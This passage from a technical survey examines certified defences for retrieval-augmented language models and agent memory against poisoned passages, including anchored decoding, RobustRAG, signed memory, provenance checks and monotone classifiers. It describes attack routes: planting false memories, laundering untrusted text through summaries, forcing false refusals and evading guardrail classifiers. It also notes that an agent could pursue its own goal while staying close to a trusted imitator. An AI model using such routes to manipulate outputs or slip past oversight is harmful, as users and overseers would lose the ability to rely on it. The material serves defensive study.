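The limit is so high because KL divergence is the average log-ratio. The log-ratio is 3.6 in the 36% of cases where the event happens and −0.4 in the rest, which averages out to 1. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound for KL similar to the one for the largest log-ratio, but it holds only if the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average. An attacker who wants one particular output would push the distribution towards a spike on that output, which violates this condition.

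| Anchor's probability | Budget (nats) | Most a KL budget allows | Most a log-ratio budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 8.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 35.7% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 9.5% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 41% | 148 in a million |

Raising an event's probability from a to 1 takes a budget of ln(1/a) under either measure, which is 4.6 nats for a 1% event and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. For smaller increases, the two budgets differ most when the event is rare, as the second half of the table shows.

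Anchored Decoding also has a version with a log-ratio budget. It multiplies the risky model's probabilities by a constant c, then caps each result at e^k times the safe model's probability for the same token, with c chosen so that the capped probabilities add up to 1. This version gave more fluent text than the KL version for the same reduction in copying, but less accurate biographies. He et al. prefer KL for copyright because courts judge overall similarity, and a single unlikely word doesn't make a text a copy. The log-ratio version is better suited to defending against fraudulent links, where a single unlikely word can do harm.

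### Results on copying

He and colleagues paired each of two safe models, Comma 7B and TinyComma 1.8B, with each of three risky ones, which were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout. They trained TinyComma themselves so that it would divide text into the same tokens as Llama 3.1. Apart from TinyComma and Llama 3.1, the other five pairs had different vocabularies, so for those the method worked one byte at a time.

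The prompts for the copying test came from 16 novels under copyright. The copying score is the share of the gap between the risky and safe models that a method closed, averaged over six measures of overlap with the original text. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5, and a separate test measured the share of factual claims in biographies that web searches supported. The results below are for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, with texts of up to 200 tokens.

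| Setting | Total budget (nats) | Longest run of copied words | Fluency | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 | 1.7 | 3.02 | 9% |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 1.5 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.86 | 48% |
| Anchored Decoding, k = 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 4.02 | 53% |
| Risky model alone | no limit | 10.7 | 4.04 | 52% |

He and colleagues report that Anchored Decoding closes up to 75% of the copying gap while keeping nearly all of the risky model's fluency and accuracy. The 75% is the threshold they used to compare methods. Anchored Decoding closed about 80% of the gap at k = 5 and about 99% at k = 1.5, though it lost some quality at k = 1.5. Among methods that reached the threshold, it had the highest fluency and accuracy for all six pairs. For the pair in the table, the best competitor scored 3.77 for fluency and 44% for accuracy.

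The guarantee is very loose at these settings. If the safe model gives each token of a novel a probability of about 5%, reproducing 200 tokens word for word with certainty uses about 600 nats (3 per token), which is within a budget of 1,000 nats. The drop in copying is an experimental result, and the guarantee would still hold with far more copying.

Running the small safe model alongside Llama 3.1 70B slowed generation by a factor of about 1.1. The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower than the risky model alone, and the wait for the first byte rose from 0.14 to 3.6 seconds, mostly because of the prefix debt. Without the debt, the byte-level version was 1.2 times slower.

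### The no-retrieval model as the anchor

He et al. suggest using their method wherever a trusted reference distribution exists, but they tested it only on memorised training data and excluded cases where the prompt itself contains the copyrighted text. Its effectiveness against hostile passages is therefore inferred from the mathematics and has not been tested.

The natural anchor for RAG is the same model without the passages, which gives the no-retrieval distribution p₀. The risky distribution comes from the model with all the passages in a single prompt. Both runs use the same vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to work in bytes. It would have to drop the prefix debt, which compares how two models score the same prompt, because here only one prompt contains the passages. Dropping the debt doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the debt only reduces the allowance. The method would take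 more compute than in the copyright tests, where the anchor was tiny. A baseline that ran the 70-billion-parameter model twice per token took twice as long.

In the mountain example, with an allowance of 0.1 nats for the current token, a hostile passage can raise Fuji's probability from 11.9% to at most 28.6%. The search sets w to 0.27 if the passage puts Fuji 2 logits ahead and to 0.045 if it puts Fuji 22 ahead, so Fuji ends at 28.6% in both cases. A fixed multiplicative weight of 1/8 let the second passage raise Fuji to 73.1%.

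The greedy choice also has an exact threshold. Let p₁ and p₂ be the anchor's probabilities for its top two tokens. The smallest KL divergence at which they can tie is

−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)

which is 0.434 for Everest and Fuji. Any smaller allowance leaves Everest on top.

Carrying allowance forward weakens this protection. With a base rate of 0.1 nats per token, if the first five tokens of an answer use none of their allowance, the sixth has 0.6 nats available, and the probability of Fuji can reach 58%. An attacker could write a passage that matches the model's predictions on every ordinary word and differs only on the name. A system that needs each token to be stable would have to stop carrying allowance forward, even though carrying it forward improved results in the copyright tests.

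Anchored Decoding limits the combined effect of all the passages, while clipping limits each passage separately. Clipping each passage's adjustment at C is also a form of anchoring, because it keeps the log-ratio between the output and p₀ within 2C for every token. Under Anchored Decoding, the model would read the passages together and could combine facts from several of them, but a single hostile passage could use the entire shared budget.

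*CPR* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2024) combines retrieval with an anchor of this kind to generate pictures from retrieved private images in a way meant to avoid copying them. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. One version averages the predictions of the base model and a retrieval-guided model at each step, and another alternates between the two. On a test of how well pictures match their captions, the base model scored 81.4, a model guided only by one retrieved image scored 66.5, and the alternating version scored 83.2.

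This result suggests that an anchor need not reduce quality, but the guarantee is hard to carry over. Averaging the two models equally fixes their weights but not the distance from the trusted model, so k depends on how far the retrieved images pull the output. Golatkar and colleagues also point out that diffusion models don't provide exact probabilities, so the true k can't be computed. Language models do provide exact probabilities. The retrieved images in the tests were all genuine.

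### When the anchor is wrong or uncertain

The budget limits the distance to the anchor whether or not the anchor is right. If the no-retrieval model gives the correct answer a probability of 1%, a KL budget of 0.1 keeps that answer at or below 8.1%, however many sound passages support it. He et al. found a mild version of this in their biographies, where accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones as they raised the budget. A large divergence was a useful sign of memorised text in the copyright setting, but in retrieval any passage containing information new to the model produces one.

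An uncertain anchor has the opposite problem of leaving the attacker a lot of room. If p₀ spreads its probability evenly over twenty mountains, a KL allowance of 1 nat lets a hostile passage raise Fuji from 5% to 56%. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves a related result for AI agents that must stay close to a model imitating trusted humans. In situations that are new to the imitator, an agent can pursue its own goal near-optimally with very little KL divergence from the imitator, even if the humans would never act that way.

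The same paper notes that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so an output distribution can be close to an imitation of a trusted source without being close to the source. Suppose the source gives "Fuji" zero probability and the imitation gives it 1%. The source is 0.01 nats from the imitation. An output distribution that gives "Fuji" 36% is about 1 nat from the imitation, but its divergence from the source is infinite.

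### When hostile text reaches the anchor

Even if the anchor's prompt leaves out the passages, a false claim that is common on the web may already be in the model's training data. He and colleagues describe the same weakness in their safe model, since openly licensed text can include blog posts that quote famous books.

Text in the prompt can also reach the output without violating the definition. Vyas and colleagues consider a user who types "print the following text" and pastes in a protected work. The safe model prints it too, so the definition holds even though the output is a copy. They regard this as reasonable for copyright, because the user did the copying, but it would be a failure in a RAG system. If an earlier answer repeated a hostile passage and the anchor's prompt includes the conversation history, the anchor has read the hostile text, and its distance from the output is a poor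 measure of that text's influence.

This can also happen within a single answer. Both models condition on the answer generated so far, as RobustRAG's fallback model does. Making "Fuji" certain in the mountain example adds 2.13 nats to the distance from the anchor. Once the word is in the text, the anchor will also readily continue with Fuji's height and location, so the rest of a false paragraph may add almost nothing. The total over the whole text correctly includes the switch to "Fuji", but a check on each later token would find no sign of manipulation.

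### When the budget grows with the answer

A base rate per token adds up to a large total over a long answer. At 0.1 nats per token, the limit for a 200-token answer is 20 nats, which is enough for the model to produce with certainty a text that has a 1 in 485 million chance under the anchor. Clipped adjustments add up similarly over an answer.

An operator could instead set one KL budget for the whole answer. With a budget of 1 nat, a bad event that has a 1% chance of occurring anywhere in the answer under the trusted model has at most a 36% chance, whatever the answer's length. Over 200 tokens, though, that budget averages 0.005 nats per token, compared with the 1.5 and 5 that He and colleagues used for the results in the table above.

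Even a fixed total limit applies to each query separately. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness for an arbitrarily small k and still let a user recover its entire training set word for word with probability above 99%. In the proof, the safe model outputs random bits and the other model's bits are slightly biased towards the training data, so a user can recover each bit by repeating queries enough times. A hostile document retrieved in thousands of searches could likewise shift the output by up to the limit each time.

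## Monotonicity requirements

The caps described so far limit the size of a shift, whichever way it goes. A monotonicity requirement limits its direction. A function f is monotone if raising its input never lowers its output, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). For lists of numbers, x ≤ y means that no entry of x exceeds the matching entry of y. Designers of robust systems use the word for two different requirements:

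- **Support monotonicity** concerns how a system combines passages. If one passage gives an answer more support and nothing else changes, that answer's score doesn't fall.
- **One-way adjustment** concerns what an input may do to a decision. An input may move the decision only in the direction that the designer considers safe, for example by raising a risk score but never lowering it.

Support monotonicity makes the worst attack easy to find, but it doesn't limit influence by itself. A plain sum of unclipped logits satisfies it, and one extreme passage can still decide the result. One-way adjustment limits influence, but only in one direction.

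### Why the worst attack lies at an extreme

Suppose a passage's support for any answer lies between 0 and 1. Suppose Everest's lead over Fuji never falls when a passage supports Everest more, and never rises when a passage supports Fuji more. Then no hostile passage can reduce the lead more than one that gives Everest 0 and Fuji 1. If Everest still leads Fuji in that case, it leads Fuji for any passage, so one check per rival answer is enough and there is no need to test every possible passage.

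The earlier bounds for summed probabilities and clipped logits came from extreme passages of this kind.

Control engineers use the same reasoning to prove that a system, such as a road network, never enters an unsafe state. If more traffic now never means less traffic later, the outcomes from a region's extreme states bound the outcomes from every other state in it. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses this method to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs needed grows linearly with the number of variables.

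This shortcut doesn't work with a shared prompt, because stronger wording in favour of Everest might make the model less likely to output "Everest". Grounded Decoding isn't monotone either, because its passages also change the mixing weight.

### RobustRAG's keyword version

The keyword version of RobustRAG, the defence from Xiang and colleagues, counts words instead of adding probabilities:

1. Have the model answer from each passage separately, and discard the "I don't know" replies. Let s be the number of answers left.
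2. Extract the keywords and key phrases from each answer by splitting it at uninformative words such as "but" and "then". Count each keyword at most once per answer.
3. Keep the keywords that appear in at least μ answers, where μ is the smaller of αs and β. For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3. For biographies, they are 0.4 and 4.
4. Sort the kept keywords alphabetically and ask the model to answer the question from them, without any passages.

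Counting each keyword once per answer caps what a passage can add, so one that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times adds only 1 to that keyword's count. The counts are also monotone. Once the attacker's passages have displaced the lowest-ranked honest ones, their content cannot lower a keyword's count among the remaining honest answers.

To build the certificate, let c be the number of honest answers that contain a keyword, and e the number of hostile passages that produce an answer. Each keyword then falls into one of three groups:

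- If c is at least μ, the system always keeps the keyword.
- If c is below μ − e, the system never keeps it, because the hostile answers can't add enough.
- If c lies in between, the attacker decides by including the keyword or leaving it out.

In the mountain example, with seven honest answers and one hostile one, μ is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Suppose the honest answers contain these keywords:

| Keyword | Honest answers containing it | Highest possible count | Result |
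|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 7 | 8 | always kept |
| Nepal | 4 | 5 | always kept |
| Himalayas | 1 | 2 | attacker decides |
| Fuji | 0 | 1 | never kept |

The attacker can therefore produce only two keyword lists, one with "Himalayas" and one without. The procedure runs the model on both and records the lower score. If both answers name Everest, the model will name Everest whatever text the hostile passage contains.

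The last step is not monotone, because adding a keyword such as "Himalayas" to the list could change the model's answer in any way. The procedure therefore has to try every combination of the keywords that the attacker controls. Fifteen such keywords already give 32,768 lists, and with more than fifteen, Xiang and colleagues count the certificate as failed. Multiple-choice questions don't need a second run of the model, because the system counts votes for each option, and a lead of more than h votes among the honest answers guarantees the result.

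### A threshold that moves with the attack

The threshold μ complicates the search for the worst case because it rises with s, the number of answers. Suppose four of the seven honest passages lead to "Everest", one to "K2", and two to "I don't know". If the hostile passage also leads to "I don't know", then s is 5, μ is 1, and K2 stays on the list. If it leads to some other answer, s is 6, μ is 1.2, and K2 drops out, so the attacker does more harm in this case by having the model abstain.

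For another question, the right name might appear in only one of the five honest answers. An irrelevant hostile answer would then raise μ above 1 and remove that name, so the attacker would do more harm by having the model answer. Because the largest number of hostile answers isn't always the worst case, the procedure repeats the three-way sorting for every number of hostile answers e from 0 to h and pools the resulting lists.

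A fixed threshold would avoid the repetition, but it would discard every keyword when too few passages produce answers. For example, a threshold of three passages would leave no keywords if only two passages produced answers.

The certificate also requires μ to be greater than e. Otherwise, hostile answers alone can put any word on the list. With two hostile passages among the eight, both can name Fuji, giving it a count of 2 against a threshold of 1.6. The model then receives both "Everest" and "Fuji" without their counts. At the default settings, the keyword certificate covers one hostile passage in eight, whereas the summed-probability vote in the earlier example withstood three. Raising α and β helps against more hostile passages but discards more honest keywords.

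Even one hostile passage is too many if few honest passages produce answers. With four honest answers and one hostile one, μ = 1, so a single mention of Fuji is enough. The printed procedure covers only words found in honest answers, so it needs a separate check to catch this case.

### What softmax does to a one-way rule

A rule that lets passages raise logits but never lower them doesn't stop Everest's probability from falling, because softmax lowers every other token's probability when one logit rises. In the background section's example, the hostile passage raised only Fuji's logit, and Fuji still became more likely than Everest. Everest can become less likely even when a passage raises its logit. For example, adding 1 to Everest's logit and 2 to Fuji's lowers Everest's probability to 73.1%.

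Malware detectors have the same problem with features that measure proportions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of how often each byte occurs in a program's readable text. An attacker may find it hard to remove text from a program, but can easily add more and so shrink the share of any given byte.

A one-way rule therefore has to apply to a quantity that isn't a share of a fixed total, such as a count or a risk score. Softmax probabilities are an exception when there are only two options, such as refusing and answering, because the probability of refusing then depends only on the difference between the two logits. If retrieved passages can never lower the refusing logit relative to the answering logit, they can never lower the probability of refusing.

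### One-way rules in malware detection

Attackers can often disguise a malicious program by adding harmless content, such as functions it never uses. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) counters this with a classifier whose malware score never falls when a feature's value rises. The classifier uses only features that an attacker can't easily lower. For example, an attacker can easily import an extra library, but removing one that the malware needs may break the program.

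Incer and colleagues rewrote some features to fit the monotonicity requirement. Attackers can easily strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't easily obtain one, so the feature records whether the signature is missing. Attackers can also swap one way of loading a library for another, so the two were merged into a single feature. Incer and colleagues dropped other features, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, because attackers can change them at will.

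The monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, compared with 74.6% at 0.9% for an ordinary classifier that used all the features. Combining the two, so that a program was flagged if either classifier flagged it, recovered most of the loss. One combination detected 73% at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Of those 73 percentage points, 56 came from the monotone classifier, and an attacker couldn't evade those detections with the easy changes the study considered. The other 17 came from the ordinary classifier, and an attacker could evade them.

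Microsoft added monotonic models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018 and runs them alongside ordinary ones for the same reason. The monotonic models ignore digital signatures, since malware can be signed too. Criminals have impersonated real businesses to obtain signing certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware carried a signature that traced back to a trusted authority. The monotonic guarantee therefore depends on correctly judging which changes are hard for an attacker to make.

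Gimenez and colleagues prove that monotone features combined with a monotone classifier are sufficient for robustness. They also argue that any robust detector can be rewritten in this form by transforming its features. However, they construct the transformed features from the detector's own scores, so the result doesn't show how to find a robust detector.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) introduces MalSets, a newer detector that reduces the loss in detection performance by changing how features are combined. It converts each feature of an Android app into a list of numbers and takes the largest value in each position, so adding features can't lower any of these maxima. A final layer with no negative weights turns the maxima into a score. None of five kinds of attack, each adding at most 100 pieces of code from harmless apps, got a detected app past MalSets. Without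 the restriction on the final layer, an attacker who knew the model succeeded about 97% of the time. The restriction lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 48.1 to 38.4. The best older monotone detector scored 23.9.

Taking the maximum score could also protect a risk check on retrieved passages. Suppose seven harmless passages each score 0.1 for risk and a hostile one scores 0.9. The average is 0.2, and adding harmless text lowers it further, while the maximum stays at 0.9. This protects only against additions. Herzog and colleagues leave open the removal of malicious features, and their guarantee doesn't cover attacks on the training data.

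A less strict rule, used in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), limits how far features that are easy to change can lower a score. The classifier can still use evidence that a program is harmless, but an attacker who fakes that evidence can lower the score only by a bounded amount. Full one-way adjustment is the case where this limit is zero.

### Risk limits that retrieved text can't loosen

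CAPTURE (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) is an assistant that remembers its user's preferences. An attacker can plant a false preference in a web page or shared document that the assistant reads. For each reply, the system generates eight candidates and scores each for usefulness to the user and safety risk. It discards any candidate whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, chooses among the rest, and refuses if none remain. Stored memories can change which reply the system chooses, but they cannot change the limit, and the risk classifier does not take them as input. If planted memories made every candidate too risky, the system would refuse.

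The limit covers only what the risk classifier measures, so it would not restrict a planted preference for short answers, for instance, which is not a safety risk. In tests, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time, and attacks adapted to the system's published weights succeeded 24.7% of the time.

*Governed Individuation* (2026) applies the idea to agents that learn from experience. Every action an agent proposes must pass a fixed check that the agent's learned parts can't modify. As long as nobody bypasses the check or replaces the policy behind it, a wrong lesson can lead to more refused actions but can't give the agent more authority.

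These designs depend on how well the fixed check recognises harm, and monotonicity can help to test that. A typical guardrail classifier multiplies the numbers in a model's internal representation of a prompt by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies the sigmoid function, which turns the sum into a probability of harm. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so the lowest sum gives the lowest probability. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) find the lowest sum over a box of representations, where each number has its own range. They take the lower end of the range where the weight is positive and the upper end where it is negative. If the first number lies between 1 and 2 with weight 2, and the second between 0 and 3 with weight −1, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. This gives a probability of 26.9%, so a classifier with a 50% threshold would miss a harmful prompt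 with that representation.

Kezins and colleagues drew such boxes around the representations of 10,000 toxic texts in three classifiers, and every box they tried contained a point that the classifier would label harmless. A box includes empty space between the real examples, so these points may not match any prompt that a person could write. The method can't convert a point back into text, so it can't be used to check whether such a prompt exists.

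### Forcing refusals

Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers have little reason to get harmless programs flagged as malware. That assumption is weaker for retrieved text, because a company might want an assistant to refuse questions about a competitor's product. A monotonicity requirement does not limit this kind of attack, because it restricts changes in only one direction.

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, measured the effect of poisoning in both directions on a guard that consults a memory of past attacks. Each memory entry pairs the conditions for blocking a request with those for allowing a similar harmless one. When the attacker added harmless requests labelled as harmful, at a poisoning rate of 20%, false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When the attacker instead added harmful requests labelled as harmless, the share of attacks that got through rose only from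 2.1% to 2.5%.

An attacker who could write entries directly into the memory raised false refusals to 32.1%, while successful attacks never exceeded 2.5%. Reducing the weight of unvetted entries to a tenth kept the planted ones from being retrieved and brought false refusals back to 10.8%.

The guard behaved much like a one-way system in these tests, but nothing in its design enforces this. Its memory includes conditions for allowing requests, and Choi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows the guard's prompt and writes false conditions. Removing the allow conditions from memory would prevent this attack but would probably make the guard much less accurate. When Choi and colleagues removed the step that learns from each attack alongside its harmless counterpart, false refusals in a test of AI agents rose from 6.3% to 26.2%.

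### When no direction is safe

The safe direction can depend on the question. Suppose retrieved text may raise an assistant's estimate of a medicine's risk but never lower it. A false warning makes the assistant more cautious with someone deciding whether to start an optional treatment, but it could lead someone else to stop taking a medicine they need. A system could choose the direction separately for each question, but it would have to make that choice without reading the retrieved passages, or a hostile passage could reverse the direction.

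Many questions have no safe direction for passages to shift the output. If Everest is the right answer and Fuji is a wrong one, a rule that let passages raise only Everest's score would require the system to have the answer already.

Changes in a user's preferences are similar, since accepting a false one and rejecting a real one are both errors. Hossain and colleagues prove that for any rule that uses only a claim's source and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference, the rate of accepting planted claims plus the rate of rejecting real ones is at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the total variation distance between planted and real claims on those two features when the attacker imitates real claims as closely as possible. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a rule that rejects 10% of real changes accepts at least 90% of planted ones. CAPTURE also uses the conversation history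 and asks the user when a claim is still uncertain.

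## Trusted sources and the assumed number of hostile inputs

A certificate like RobustRAG's assumes that at most h of the retrieved passages are hostile, but an operator can't derive h from the mathematics. In the mountain example, the summed-probability vote still ranks Everest first with three hostile passages among eight, but not with four. Anyone relying on that result needs a reason to believe that an attacker can't place a fourth.

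The reason to trust a retrieved passage has to come from outside its text, since an attacker can write whatever they like. A cryptographic signature can establish who stored a text, and a provenance record can establish where it came from. A high search rank may also be hard for an attacker to obtain.

### Signed memory entries

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) applies signatures to AI agents that store notes from past conversations and retrieve them later, sometimes for other users. When the agent saves an entry, a server computes a tag from the text, the session number, the time and a secret key. At retrieval, the server recomputes the tag and drops any entry whose tag doesn't match. An attacker who breaks into the database without the key would have to guess a 256-bit number to forge an entry.

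Against that attacker, h is effectively zero. But a valid tag shows only that an entry came through the normal route. A legitimate user can tell the agent something false, and the server will sign the resulting note. SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval) therefore adds a second defence, which assumes that at most h signed entries are hostile:

1. Retrieve the m signed entries most similar to the question, where m is 20.
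2. Draw five of them at random and have the model answer from those five.
3. Do this five times, with a fresh draw from the same 20 entries each time.
4. Have a language model, the judge, label each answer correct, malicious or neither.
5. Find the most common label and return the first answer that has it.

A hostile entry written to match the question would normally rank near the top and reach the prompt every time. Here, each of the 20 entries has the same chance of being in a draw, so a hostile entry's rank within the 20 makes no difference.

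### Deriving the bound

Each draw leaves out 15 of the 20 entries, so it misses a single hostile entry with probability 15/20, or 0.75. If there are three hostile entries, it misses all of them with probability 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or 0.399. In general, if h of m entries are hostile, a draw of k entries contains none of them with probability C(m − h, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

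Let c be the chance that a draw contains at least one hostile entry. The proof assumes that every such run gives the malicious answer and that no clean run does. A malicious majority then needs at least three contaminated runs out of five, which has probability

10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵

With one hostile entry, c is 0.25 and the three terms are 0.088, 0.015 and 0.001, which sum to 10.4%. With three hostile entries, c is 0.601 and the terms are 0.346, 0.260 and 0.078, which sum to 68.4%.

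| Hostile entries among 20 | Chance that a draw contains one | Bound on a malicious majority | Entries needed for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 57 |

Adding runs helps only while most draws are clean. Going from five runs to seven lowers the bound to 7.1% with one hostile entry, but raises it to about 71% with three.

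The proof counts majorities, but step 5 picks the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither. The procedure doesn't specify how to break the tie. If ties went to the attacker, two contaminated runs could be enough for the malicious answer to win, and the bound for one hostile entry would be 36.7%.

The same arithmetic applies to honest entries. If only one of the 20 contains the answer, that entry has a 25% chance of appearing in each draw and only a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of five runs.

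### How SMSR did in tests

Sharma wrote 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, such as how much an employee may spend without the finance chief's approval. The memory held ten genuine entries, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was both agent and judge. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker planted plain false statements. Each rate for signed entries with random draws comes from 450 trials, and each of the other rates comes from 15.

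| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and random draws | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsigned entry | 93.3% | 0% | 0% | about 0% |
| One signed entry | 93.3% | 100% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| Three signed entries | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92.7% | 94.5% |

The bounds are high because the draws came from only 11 or 13 entries. With 20 genuine entries in memory, an attack using one signed hostile entry succeeded 8.0% of the time, below the bound of 10.4%. The rate was the same with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent.

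In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which wrote and signed the false entry itself. That entry reached the retrieved pool in all 150 trials. The attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without a defence and 5.3% with SMSR.

The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85% and took ten model calls per question instead of one. Sharma also tested a simpler defence that compares the answer with the one the model gives without retrieval, and uses the no-retrieval answer if they differ. It has no certificate, but only 3.8% of attacks succeeded. However, a model with no knowledge of the company can't answer without retrieval, so this fallback would also discard the information in the genuine entries whenever it was triggered.

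### Voting by text, and what the judge has to know

Sharma's first reason for using a judge is that votes on the exact wording of answers favour the attacker. A false entry tends to produce the same sentence each time, such as "The limit is $50,000", while clean runs may say in different words that they don't know. Two identical false answers can then win the vote against three honest answers that are worded differently. On the same 15 sets of runs, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time with voting by text and 13.3% with voting by label. The true gap is probably smaller, since the success rate with voting by label rose to 37.8% over 450 trials. Sharma didn't repeat the text vote at that scale.

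But a judge that can correctly label answers as malicious makes the vote unnecessary, because the system could return any answer without that label. With one hostile entry among 20, every answer would be labelled malicious only if all five draws contained the entry, which happens about once in a thousand questions. SMSR instead returns the malicious answer whenever "malicious" is the most common label.

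Every test question came with the right answer and the attacker's answer specified in advance, but an operator wouldn't have either. To check the judge, a second model relabelled 84 answers and agreed with it on 97.6%, but no person labelled any.

The 10.4% bound would hold with a weaker judge that only decides whether two answers mean the same thing, as long as the system returned an answer only when at least three of the five runs agreed on it. A false answer would still need three contaminated runs, and ties would no longer matter. Sharma didn't test this version.

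### The impossibility theorem for content filters

Sharma also argues that signatures are necessary, using a theorem that no deterministic filter that judges entries only by their content can give a useful guarantee against an attacker who can adapt. Sharma assumes that for any question there is a fluent text whose embedding is as close to the question's as the attacker needs. The proof adds a false claim to such a text and concludes that the filter must let it in because it passes any threshold.

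The conclusion follows for filters that measure relevance, but the theorem is stated for all content filters. A filter that rejects every text naming Fuji as the highest mountain is deterministic and looks only at content, yet it would keep this text out however relevant it was. The proof assumes, without stating it, that the filter checks only thresholds the attacker can meet.

A sound argument would start from a filter that cannot distinguish true passages from false ones, as in the earlier case of three Everest passages and three equally plausible Fuji ones. Even then, RobustRAG gives a certificate without signatures by assuming a limit on h. Sharma acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover SMSR's random draws because they also rely on such a limit.

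The theorem's practical point has good support. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a four-stage screening system on 360 plainly worded false memories. The system refused none of them, though it caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test. One false memory stated that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20, and the wording gave no sign of the error.

### What keeps h small

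To justify a small h, Sharma suggests limiting how many entries each user can write, rejecting near-duplicates, and keeping logs so that operators can remove hostile entries later. But an attacker with several accounts gets several quotas, and can paraphrase entries to get past the near-duplicate check. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that a check at upload can't distinguish coordinated hostile documents from an ordinary bulk upload on one topic.

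Source labels can also be lost or upgraded. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to make untrusted text look trusted. The agent can summarise a hostile web page, so that the note looks like the agent's own. A trusted tool can repeat text that the attacker fed into it. Or the attacker can plant several texts that appear to confirm each other. These methods succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences.

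When the agent writes a memory entry, Louck's remedy records the entry's origin based on the channel it arrived on rather than its content. Anything derived from an untrusted text stays untrusted. Such a text can lead to a payment or another consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant detail or the user approves that exact action. No attack succeeded against this system in tests on eight models. An exhaustive computer check found no violation in a small model of the system with three memory slots and two sessions.

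Louck's guarantee assumes that the channel labels are correct, and it covers the agent's actions rather than its answers. Untrusted entries can still influence what the agent tells the user, so the guarantee doesn't cap the shift in the output distribution.

### RAGShield

In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) proposes provenance checks for government document collections. In the first version of the system, each document needs a valid signature and a matching content hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Retrieval then gives more weight to more trusted sources, and further checks compare each new document with those already in the collection. Patil notes that most government documents have no signing infrastructure yet.

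The tests used 200 questions and 500 passages from Natural Questions. The signature check alone cut the success rate of outsiders' attacks from 13.0% to zero. An insider with valid credentials succeeded 8.0% of the time with or without the check. Comparing new documents with the existing collection also stopped the insider, but only if that collection was accurate. When 10% of it was already false, 12.9% of attacks succeeded.

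Insiders could also edit an existing document instead of adding one. Changing one number in 20 documents, such as 1788 to 1789, succeeded 17.5% of the time, because the comparison skipped documents already in the collection. Patil suggests recording every document's hash at the start and requiring new approval for each change.

The revised version extracts dollar amounts and percentages and compares them with figures from other documents. It detected all 430 altered figures that Patil generated from real tax documents, while defences based on embeddings missed 79% to 90% of them. Raising a tax deduction by $50,000 barely changed a passage's embedding (cosine similarity 0.9998). A vote may not help, since often only one retrieved passage gives a particular figure. Patil's comparison needs a second honest document with the same figure, but that document doesn't have to be retrieved.

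### Search rank as evidence

ReliabilityRAG, from Shen and colleagues, uses search rank, which RobustRAG's designers had set aside as too easy to manipulate. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades making it hard to push a bad page to the top. The method works as follows:

1. Have the model answer from each passage separately and discard the "I don't know" replies.
2. Give every pair of answers to a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text contradicts another. Draw a line between two passages if the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5.
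3. Find the largest set of passages with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set.
4. If several sets are equally large, choose the one that includes the highest-ranked passages.
5. Put all the passages from that set in one prompt and generate the answer.

For 20 passages, step 3 checks about a million subsets, which takes milliseconds. In the mountain example with one hostile passage, lines connect the Fuji passage to all seven Everest passages, and those seven form the largest set. With four hostile passages, there are two sets of four, and the method selects the one containing the top-ranked passage. If most of the passages are hostile, it selects the hostile set regardless of rank.

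The method selects exactly the honest passages if they are in the majority, the contradiction model makes no errors, all honest answers are compatible with each other, and every hostile answer contradicts them.

A second theorem allows the model to make some errors in detecting contradictions, if at most a fifth of the passages are hostile. Let m now be the number of honest passages and μ a constant below ½. The probability that the model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be less than μ/m. The probability that it misses a contradiction between an honest and a hostile answer must be less than about ((1 − μ)m − 1)/(2.72m). The chance of selecting any hostile passage then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

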